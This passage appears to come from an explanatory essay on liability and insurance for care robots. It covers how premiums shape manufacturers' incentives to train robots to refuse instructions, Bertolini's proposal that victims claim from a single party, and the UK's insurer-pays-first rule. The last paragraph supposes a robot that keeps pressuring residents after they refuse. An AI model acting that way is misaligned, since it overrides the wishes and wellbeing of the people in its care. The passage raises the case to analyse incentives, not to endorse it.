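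The way insurers set premiums therefore affects whether manufacturers pay for better training. Suppose 10,000 robots cause 20 injuries a year at €30,000 each. The insurer has to charge €60 per robot each year to cover the claims. If better training on when to refuse instructions would cut the injuries to five, the claims would fall to €15 per robot, saving €450,000 a year. If lower premiums pass this saving to the manufacturer, it has a reason to pay for the training. With a flat premium, the insurer keeps the saving. Early on, insurers will have few claims to learn from, so they would need audits and training records to judge which manufacturers are careful.

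Andrea Bertolini, a private-law scholar, argued in Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* (2017) that it often makes sense to separate compensating victims from keeping products safe. He suggested letting victims claim from a single party, the one best able to reduce the risk and insure against it. Britain already has a version of this for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

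When a care robot does harm, the manufacturer should usually pay first, because it selects the contractors, runs the tests, decides who may teach the robot, and can update every copy. It should carry the insurance and then recover the money from a contractor that supplied careless recordings or a care home that ignored bruises. However, insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay. A robot that keeps pressuring residents after they refuse, every evening but without injuring anyone, will lead to hardly any claims, so its manufacturer will pay no higher a premium than one whose robot stops at the first refusal.
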